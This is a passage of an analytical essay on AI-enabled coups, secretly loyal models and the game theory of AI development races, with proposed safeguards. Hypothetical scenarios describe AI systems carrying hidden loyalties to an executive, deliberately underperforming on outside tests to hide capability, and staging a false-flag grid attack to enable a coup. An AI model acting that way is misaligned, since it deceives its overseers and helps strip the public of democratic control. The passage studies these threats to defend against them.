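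A sceptic might expect oversight to prevent a coup, because legislators and judges would insist that military AI systems refuse illegal orders, and generals would not want a president to bypass them. Forethought replies that authorities disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. An AI system usually knows less about its situation than a soldier, who can look out of the window or phone home, and its controllers can feed it false reports. A leader with a strong AI adviser could also search for a legal argument that the military systems would accept. These are good reasons not to rely on an AI system's legal judgement alone. They are weaker objections to a simpler safeguard that Forethought also recommends, requiring several officials to approve a system's actions so that no single person commands enough force for a coup.

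A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. In Forethought's account, an executive who has replaced the research staff with AI could tell it to make the next generation of models loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and a later generation might eventually control weapons. Making a model that pursues his interests in unforeseen situations would be much harder than planting a trigger that makes a model misbehave on a few chosen inputs. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide a goal until a cue appears. However, Forethought judged in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed.

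Auditors might well find a hidden loyalty in an AI system. Forethought cites an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. An executive could withhold the data, citing trade secrets or national security, and the auditors' own AI might be weaker than the system under inspection. How serious a danger secret loyalties pose therefore depends a good deal on whether the law gives auditors access to training data.

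### Sole access to the strongest systems

Forethought expects access to the strongest AI models to narrow, both across projects and within them. Training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can afford to compete. Many researchers within a project now have access to its strongest models, including versions without the safeguards that customers get, because they need them for their work. Once AI does the research, the company can withdraw this access, perhaps leaving it only to executives and a few officials.

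In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam doubts that anyone could hold such a monopoly. He argues that competition among several closed laboratories weakens it and that open-weight models weaken it further. Forethought's own figures partly support him. The cost of training a frontier model grows about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls to a third each year. If a frontier model costs $1 billion today, a follower could match it in two years for about $110 million, assuming the price of computing stayed the same, while the new frontier model would cost more than $6 billion. Older abilities would therefore spread widely, but fewer developers could afford to build the newest ones.

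A plotter with the newest system would face defenders who had last year's. The defenders would probably be well enough equipped if progress were slow, but if it were very fast, last year's hacking tools might be useless against this year's. Naam says he would reconsider his position if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction.

### A head of state's attempt

Forethought sketches several routes a head of state could take, which can be combined into one sequence. After a foreign cyberattack, a popular president moves the country's leading AI projects into a new agency and demands personal access to its strongest system. With the system's advice, the president's party wins an election by a landslide. Ministries then replace many civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and barely checks whether they are legal. The army, worried about a rival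 power, buys robots whose training doesn't specify whether to follow the law or the president when the two conflict.

Parliament eventually tries to cut the programme's budget. The president's system disables part of the power grid and makes the attack look foreign, which gives the president grounds to declare an emergency. Robots close the parliament building. The army's remaining human officers ask their AI advisers what is happening, are told that the rest of the army supports the president, and stay in their barracks.

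The president would most likely be stopped at the purchase of the robots. Parliament has to fund them, generals have to approve the design, and a supplier has to build them, and each can still refuse. They could also insist on joint approval of orders, or buy from independent developers so that one flaw does not affect the whole force. The generals have a selfish reason to object, since the robots would make them dispensable. The earlier steps are harder to oppose because each looks like ordinary administration. After the purchase, strikes and mass refusal would lose much of their force. Truthdig's 53% would then be a poor guide, because it comes from regimes that still needed their workers and soldiers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. This might help parliament recognise the staged attack, but its members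 would still have to act before the robots arrived.

### A company leader's attempt

Suppose a company's AI becomes able to do all of the company's research. The chief executive moves the human researchers to other work and keeps an unrestricted version of the model for himself. He has it make the next generation secretly loyal to him. When outsiders test the company's systems, the systems deliberately perform badly, which hides how far ahead the company is. The company then earns and raises trillions of dollars and builds factories run by robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the factories switch to making small armed drones, which attack the officials who could resist.

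In this version the government would most likely stop him while he was building the factories, which need land, electricity and suppliers and so are harder to hide than what a model in a data centre can do. Forethought points out that antitrust cases take years and that an executive could hide his holdings in subsidiaries. But governments can act much faster when they believe their security is at stake, as the US order against foreign use of Anthropic's Fable model showed. That order is good evidence about today's companies, which have no forces of their own, but weaker evidence about a company with a robot workforce and a large secret lead.

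The executive could avoid building factories by selling secretly loyal systems to the army. The army's own tests might come too late to find anything, so the best chance to stop him would be much earlier, while human researchers could still read the code and the training records. Forethought recommends that several people review every change, and that the company store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places so that later tampering can be detected.

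Safeguards may still be worth having even if a determined executive could remove them. Forethought expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would act only if power were easy to gain. An executive who would never organise a conspiracy might still ask an unrestricted model how to deal with a hostile regulator and be tempted by the answer.

### Cotra on companies and nations

Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's systems became so strong that nothing else could check them, a government would have to rely on that company's product for protection against the same product. The systems the company sold to the government could actually be loyal to its chief executive. Or the company could sell nothing and use its private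 workforce of AI systems to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

Cotra acknowledges that nothing like this gap exists now. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their newest models are at least as close. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model is only three points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. For a company to overpower a nation, AI would have to speed up AI research so much that a few months' lead became a vast difference in capability. The company would also have to keep its methods from its rivals meanwhile, and the government would have to fail to step in.

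A reader who posts as Linch replied that the government would probably step in. He thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what the most advanced AI systems obey. This would remove the danger posed by the company but give the president much of what the head of state in the earlier scenario needed.

Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but warns that a closer race leaves less time for safety work and that such a balance would be hard to engineer. She is more interested in legally requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would verify both. The sales requirement would prevent a company from secretly pulling ahead, but it conflicts with caution about release. A company holding back a dangerous hacking system while it fixed the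 flaws would have to either stop using the system or offer it to everyone.

### Whether a lead over other states would be decisive

A group that seized its own state would still need a decisive strategic advantage to dominate all the others. Forethought suggests that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might get one by preventing others from developing AI, by inventing weapons as disruptive as nuclear ones, or by growing much faster than everyone else. According to Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), the idea that one power will end up dominant assumes that AI will be able to improve itself very rapidly and that better technology concentrates power. The essay rejects this idea and questions whether a single agent could stay coherent even within a limited domain. One assumption could also hold without the other, since AI might improve itself very rapidly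 while weaker states kept the means to resist.

A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if its AI is worse than the leading actor's, because a few surviving warheads are enough. Suppose the state has ten missile submarines at sea, and the leading actor's AI gives it a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, it sinks all ten about 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, at least one submarine survives and can destroy many cities. Even at 99% per submarine, the chance that at least one survives is almost 10%, which few governments would accept. A flaw common to all ten submarines would make the attacker's odds much better. The target state could worsen those odds by sending out decoys, putting more submarines to sea or taking its command systems off any network that AI could attack.

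The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not impose its will on the Soviet Union. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, the economist Kaushik Basu points out that the only use of atomic bombs in war came during the American monopoly, and that restraint took hold after other countries had the bomb. These facts suggest that a monopoly on a weapon can tempt a country to use it without bringing lasting dominance. But this is a single case, and a country with a monopoly on advanced AI could use the technology to prevent others from catching up.

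Nuclear deterrence has two important gaps. First, a leader in AI might never attack but grow richer until its rivals depended on it, and a threat to start a nuclear war over economic growth is hard to believe. Second, deterrence does not prevent a coup at home, because a state cannot threaten to bomb its own capital. Whoever seized power in a nuclear-armed state would inherit its arsenal, which would deter foreign governments from intervening.

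Espionage could shorten a lead. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, report that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached many of its algorithmic secrets. A major intelligence service could probably do the same. According to Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, fears that if a laboratory delayed a very powerful system for safety's sake, the system or its methods would leak. A stolen model goes out of date, and does so sooner if the leader's systems are improving quickly. Stolen methods would be more valuable, because a thief with enough chips could use them to start improving its own systems just as fast.

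New technology also takes time to spread through armies and economies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises forecasts of catastrophe that neglect how technologies develop and spread in practice. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Suppose a company with 0.5% doubled its income every year while everyone else's stood still. It would need between seven and eight years to match the rest of the world combined, which would give governments plenty of time to tax it, regulate it or take it over. This delay affects hacking less, because the attacker needs no new factories and the target's computers are already connected. But the effects of hacking may not last, since the victim can disconnect and repair its systems.

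People who expect a decisive advantage usually answer that AI would shorten all these delays. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then mean a gap in capability comparable to the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The leader might design new weapons, and the robots to build them, before its rivals understood what they were facing. But the 40% covers only software progress. The leader would still have to turn that progress into weapons that worked against an enemy with nuclear missiles, so the chance of a decisive advantage by this route must be lower.

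Several well-informed people think the speed-up is near. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year, unless development slows. In the lectures *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he describes the advantages such AI would have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. He is mainly worried that AI systems would take over by themselves, but anyone the systems obeyed would have the same advantages.

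A lead in AI could be large enough for a coup but far too small to dominate the world. A president who already commands the army needs an edge only over domestic opponents, who may have no comparable AI, whereas a country trying to dominate nuclear-armed rivals needs near-certain success against several prepared enemies at once.

### What the probability estimates mean

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates how likely it is that a very small group ends up in control of humanity's future. The essay, which also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance at about 23% for a group of fewer than 25 people. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century, and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Solving alignment doesn't remove this danger. As *extreme power concentration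 a map and research directions* argues, obedient AI gives immense power to whoever controls it, because they come to need other people less and less.

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus gives them a smaller share mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

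nonplus produced these numbers by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make the estimates consistent with each other but not more accurate, and nobody can check them against past cases because superintelligence has never existed. Small changes in the inputs can also change the result a great deal. If a route has five steps that must all succeed, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the route has a 17% chance overall. At 80% per step the overall chance is 33%, and at 60% it is 8%. No available evidence could distinguish 60% from 80% for a step such as "the army accepts the robots". nonplus acknowledges that the ranges are wide.

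The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence is developed and that its developers have solved alignment, so it is not the overall chance of such a takeover. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that developers would then have solved alignment, would put the chance of both at 30%. The estimate would then contribute about 7 percentage points to the overall risk. Any risk of concentrated power without superintelligence or reliable alignment would add to that.

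The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the percentages, because an error that affects all of them, such as overestimating how capable AI will become, may leave the ranking unchanged. But an error about the speed of progress would affect some routes more than others. The low figure for companies is based on the assumption that a government will notice a dangerous company and still be strong enough to stop it, and both could become less likely if AI research accelerated very quickly.

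## How fear of a rival's aims speeds a race

Nobody can estimate precisely how likely a rival is to seize power with AI, but competitors act on their fears, and fear alone can make a race more dangerous. The race to build the atomic bomb is an early example. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to take up the subject, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes this remark and adds that the physicist Edward Teller, who feared a fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere, privately asked for a delay to allow more calculations. The scientists concluded that ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues kept worrying until after the first test. They would presumably have felt free to take longer if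 their only rival had been a country they did not fear, such as Canada.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known mathematical treatment of this pressure. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so greater capability and fewer precautions both help a team win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

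A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which is how much worse a team thinks a rival's safe victory is than its own. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by d in capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − d. The follower's AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower. If the follower gives way instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower gets 1 − e when it does. Giving way is therefore worth s(1 − e). The follower gives way as long as

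s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of s = d/e when d ≤ e ≤ 1. If e is smaller than d, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top two teams in a race of any size.

Suppose the leader is ahead by d = 0.2. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With an enmity of 1, it is 0.2. The higher enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, although the technology and both teams' abilities have not changed.

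Even the 50% is a best case, because the derivation assumes that the leader chooses first. If the teams instead choose at the same time, a follower that expects to lose is not harmed by its own lack of precautions, so it could set its safety at zero and force the leader to lower its safety to 0.2, even when enmity is low. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing its choice alone. The formula d/e gives the safest of several such equilibria.

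### How suspicion raises enmity

Enmity in this sense can come from fear of a rival's aims, without hatred. Suppose the follower values a well-meaning rival's success at 0.8, and the success of a rival that would use AI to rule or wreck its country at 0, the same as a disaster. If it sees a 10% chance that the leader has such aims, the leader's success is worth 0.72 to it on average, so e is 0.28. With d = 0.2, the leader's safety is about 0.71. If the follower comes to see a 60% chance, the average falls to 0.32, e rises to 0.68, and the leader's safety drops to about 0.29. The chance of disaster therefore rises from about 29% to 71%, even if the leader's real aims are the same in both cases.

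Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader would rather win whatever it thinks of the follower, so its own enmity doesn't affect how careful it can be without losing its lead. A leader that wants more time to test its systems therefore has a selfish reason to make itself less frightening, for example by accepting limits on its use of AI that the follower can verify. Dario Amodei's recommendation that democracies use AI to weaken autocracies from within makes democracies more frightening to Beijing. Money can also lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI developers to share extraordinary profits, which would leave the losers better off. Such a promise would do little to reassure a follower that worries the winner will rule it.

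The paper does not cover enmity above 1, so the following extension is ours. If e is greater than 1, the follower prefers a disaster to the leader's victory. Giving way has negative value for the follower, while winning with no precautions has a value of zero, so it cuts its safety to zero. The leader can still win with a safety level of d, because the follower has nothing left to cut. The leader therefore stays at d however high enmity goes, and with d = 0.2 the chance of disaster stays at 80%. In reality, such a follower would probably do more than cut corners, since it would also have reason to try to wreck the leader's project.

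A greater fear of disaster lowers e. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether two states would accept a moratorium, and they let disaster be far worse than a rival's victory. They consider this essential, and say that otherwise a model treats losing control of AI as no worse than being subordinate to the rival. The original model can accommodate much of their point because e measures the loss from defeat relative to the loss from disaster. Suppose a follower values its own victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −4. Adding 4 to each value and dividing by 5 puts them on the model's scale, where disaster is worth 0, victory 1 and defeat 0.8. Then e is only 0.2, and a leader with d = 0.2 can be completely safe. If the follower thought disaster no worse than defeat, e would be 1. So warning about a rival's aims tends to raise e, while warning about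 losing control of AI tends to lower it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The formula gives a risk that high even when hostility is fairly low. With d = 0.2, the chance of disaster reaches 10% when e is 0.22, meaning the follower values the rival's safe victory at 78% of its own.

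*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a "rivalry coefficient" that acts much like enmity. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus the coefficient times its opponent's capability. Since safety work slows capability, each state cuts safety to the minimum. But this measure of security contains no term for disaster, so the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The older model better describes a state that fears both its rival and its own technology.

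### What the teams know, and how many there are

The general version of the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: no team knows anyone's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

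| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability. A team that knows only its own capability (private information) takes risks if it finds it is weak. If both teams know both capabilities (full information), the leader takes risks when the follower is close behind. Full information is more dangerous than private information when enmity is high, as in the first row. It is safer when skill matters little and enmity is lower, because the leader sometimes learns that it is far enough ahead to be careful.

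The team with the highest score always wins in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, so that a small lead only improves a state's chances. They find that publishing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only if small leads usually decide the race. Otherwise the main effect is that some states discover they are far apart and compete less. This bears on OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to publish its internal record of perplexity, from which rivals can judge roughly how good its unreleased models are. If a lead of a few weeks would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a close rival could conclude from the record that cutting corners would be worthwhile. The record is more likely to ease competition if companies will keep overtaking one another for years.

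More teams usually mean more danger. With μ = 1, e = 1 and full information, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. But more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance is then about 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

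### Prizes that the losers share

The original model gives everything to one winner, whereas AI companies share a market and can recover from falling behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lets the losers keep something. Three labs each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. In the model, labs that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

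The difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Gan calls this the hurdle, and for N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs the hurdle is 8.3%, meaning that a lab accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25%. It is higher in a race for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and it hopes to take the prize from the others.

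The model can't show that real labs race for these reasons. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs raced as fast as the scenario assumed. The comparisons between cases are more informative than the percentages.

In Gan's main case, a losing lab keeps a quarter of what the winner gets, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. That figure comes from commercial motives alone and excludes any fear of what the winner might do to a country, but the formula can show what such fear would add. If suspicion reduced the value of losing from a quarter of the winner's payoff to a seventh, enmity would be about 0.86 and the hurdle about 10.8%. Gan's labs would then put all the computing power they could into stronger models, taking 14.6 months and running an 81% chance of catastrophe. The increase is modest because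 the labs were already racing hard for money.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, each will race even though it expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. This could account for executives who warn about AI and build it anyway, but hypocrisy could too, and the model doesn't distinguish the two.

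### Races with more than one move

Teams in the original model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do, whereas real companies watch one another for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. "Pacing" means keeping AI level with safety research.

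Both firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. In between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, pacing would raise them by 10%, and the rate of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that the firms do better jointly by pacing only if the rate of disaster exceeds 10% a year. Below that, even two firms that trusted each other completely would race. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

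Transparency helps in this model, unlike in the original. When a firm's progress stays hidden until release, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking an understanding between them more tempting. A team that moves only once can use information about a rival only to decide how many corners to cut, but a team that moves repeatedly can also use it to make its own restraint depend on the rival's.

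*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did. Neither can be sure that the other is rational, since it might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because neither rational firm sees any point in stopping first. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing forever are both possible. Slightly better monitoring can then make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped, but very fast monitoring removes that temptation.

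This result doesn't depend on enmity in the earlier sense. A firm might be content for its rival to win safely and still race because it believes the rival will never stop. A reputation for recklessness can therefore drive a race, as can a reputation for malice, but the remedies differ. Reassuring rivals about a company's political aims would lower enmity but would not help if they expected the company to ignore every safety warning. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Taken at face value, these statements suggest that leading companies face the trust problem that *Racing to Ruin* describes, although an executive loses little by offering to pause on a condition he expects nobody to meet.

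Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *To regulate or not* (2019) presented an early model of a race over many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster but run a personal risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but they increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

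The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants' choices, they found that seeing an opponent play unsafely nearly doubled a player's odds of doing the same in the next round. The evidence for the claim in their title, that being ahead or behind affects how people play, is weaker. That effect was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113).

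The imitation fits the idea that people race because they expect others to. But the researchers had not planned these tests in advance, and in their game a setback hurt only the reckless player, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The players also had no reason to fear what a winner would do to them, so the experiment provides some evidence about competition but almost none about enmity.

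### Safety that does more than slow a team down

In the original model, safety work only slows development. A reader of the LessWrong post *ai arms race* objected that developers must make a system at least somewhat safe for it to be effective in the real world. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which safety work and research progress complement each other, so that more of one makes the other more valuable. The objection is convincing for faults that customers notice. A company that sells an AI accountant will fix its arithmetic whether or not it has a rival. The objection is less convincing for a system that behaves well in ordinary use but deceives its developers once in ten thousand tasks, because a company can sell that system at a profit for a long time.

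Better safety can also encourage speed. When Gan makes every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs raise the share they use to build stronger models from 50% to 75%, taking all of the extra computing power from what they use to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but a common limit on speed would reduce it far more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect among states. Making the riskiest technologies safer may persuade competitors who were holding them back to start using them.

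*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the claim that a wide gap between rivals is safer than a narrow one. In its model, states can use a risky technology at once or wait until they have learned how to reduce the danger. A moderately hostile follower waits unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is fairly close behind gambles on the risky version to get ahead, but has less reason to do so if it catches up. So when each side fears that the other would rule it, a policy of keeping a capable rival slightly behind indefinitely, for example by a few months, could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

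### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

In most of these models, having fewer competitors is safer. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 81% with four or five labs, 75% with three and 53% with two. With a single lab, the formula for the hurdle reduces to r, as it does under a common rule, which implies a 6% chance. One lab's restraint also works better when it has few rivals. With N labs that are nearly equal, the others respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what a losing lab keeps, and otherwise they speed up. In Gan's main case the prize is three times what a losing lab keeps, so a single rival would slow down, two would barely react, and three would speed up.

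Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also conclude that consolidation can help in some environments. They add that when there are few firms, giving them more resources may improve safety, because the firms can then pursue both safety work and speed. But the researchers see merit in one kind of new entrant, a government project that puts safety first and so encourages private firms to be more careful. According to the University of Chicago, Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

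In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

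Such a promise could make a large difference if a company kept it. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team and 0.5 ahead of the third, and everyone's enmity is 1. The leader's safety is then 0.2. If the second team drops out, the third becomes the nearest rival, and the leader can raise its safety to 0.5. But if the second and third teams merge, they might close the gap with the leader and make the race more dangerous. The danger therefore depends on which teams merge as well as how many remain.

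The Charter's clause on helping other projects let OpenAI decide which ones deserved help. OpenAI would choose a project it already trusted, so the clause would have reduced the pressure to race least when fear of a rival was strongest. In 2017 OpenAI's founders had feared that Hassabis might use AI to create a dictatorship, and they could hardly have called DeepMind value-aligned while believing this. The clause also assumed that one project would be clearly ahead. If two companies with similar promises each had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, both could say that the other should stop.

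OpenAI once promised to step aside and help a careful rival win, but the principles it published in April 2026 don't mention this, according to Euronews (2026). Sam Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. OpenAI now held that there shouldn't be a single winner. That view also suits a company that sells access to AI, but one can doubt Altman's motives and still take his argument seriously.

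### One project or many

A government could merge competing projects without waiting for companies to volunteer. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI first. Others have proposed an international laboratory whose members would share the work and the results, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. Armstrong and colleagues had already listed joint projects and shared technology among the ways to reduce enmity.

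A national project would leave the race between countries in place. Suppose the leading American lab is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.4, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese lab with an enmity of 1. The domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25, and the Chinese lab would limit it to 0.3. If the two American labs merge without gaining any capability, the leader's safety rises only from 0.25 to 0.3. Pooling their chips and staff might widen the lead over China and allow more caution. But a programme with the declared purpose of developing advanced AI first would be unlikely to reassure Beijing, and if China merged its own labs in response, the gap could close again.

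An international project could lower enmity much further, since members that share control of the result have less reason to fear each other's victory, but they would need to believe that the sharing was real. The country that hosts the chips and the trained model could seize them. A state that expected this might join the project while secretly continuing its own at home, which would bring back the race with less transparency than before.

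The main argument against a single project is that it removes rivals who could resist a seizure of power. When several companies have comparable systems, one company's AI can check another's for hidden loyalties, and a president who captures one project doesn't control them all. If the single project is national, the head of government may already be in charge of it.

Merging competing AI projects into one could reduce the chance of disaster but increase the chance that somebody uses the AI to take power, and the second effect could cancel the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several competing projects carry a 40% chance of disaster and, if their AI works, a 5% chance of a power grab. The chance of either outcome is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 43%. If a single project halves the chance of disaster to 20% but raises the chance of a power grab, if its AI works, to 30%, the total is 0.20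 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. A merger that makes AI more likely to work also makes it matter more who controls it. Someone who thinks current competition is almost certain to end in disaster should still prefer the merger, but who runs the project should be a greater concern for those who think the technical problems are manageable.

In the race models, teams care who wins, but the chance that a winner abuses its victory doesn't depend on how many rivals remain. In reality it probably does, and people outside a single project would take this into account. If they expect the project to answer to one leader, their enmity will rise, and those who can still compete will cut more corners on safety. A single project would therefore need checks that outsiders could see, such as the shared access and joint approvals that Forethought proposes to prevent coups.

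In theory, sharing the technology widely would deal with both the race and the concentration of power. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its findings about stronger models at once. No lab can then get ahead, so none gains by moving faster. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so each has to weigh all the danger it adds. The labs slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone enforcing it.

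Altman's proposal differs because customers can use a model without learning how to build the next one, so OpenAI can sell access to everyone and still race Anthropic for the lead. Real open-weight releases also fall short of Gan's ideal, because they come after a delay that gives the publisher a head start, and because companies keep some of their research private. Gan acknowledges that published findings would also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

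Published methods would also reach rogue developers. Gan's labs slow down because they fear a shared catastrophe, but that fear would not restrain a malicious or reckless group, which would get methods it could not have developed itself. A small group would still need chips to train a frontier model, which limits what it can do with published methods, but it needs far fewer to run or alter a model whose weights are public. Governments could instead monitor how much computing power each lab uses for safety. Gan distinguishes this policy from open source because it makes no findings public. Monitoring would give a rogue developer nothing to copy, but the labs would still have a prize to race for.

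## When to act if a reckless developer may deploy first

Monitoring and shared rules can slow the labs that accept them, but even those labs may see a less careful developer getting ready to deploy. *Racing through a minefield* (Holden Karnofsky, 2022) compares the deployment problem to a race through a minefield, where every runner wants to stay ahead but anyone who runs too fast can set off a mine big enough to endanger them all. Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic.

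In the race model, teams cut corners because they want to win. In Karnofsky's account, a cautious developer might be content to lose to another cautious developer but still have a reason to hurry, because a reckless one behind them might deploy first. He hopes that cautious actors together will always be strong enough to contain incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying dangerous systems or by preventing those systems from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious actors gave up AI altogether, the incautious ones would end up with the most powerful systems.

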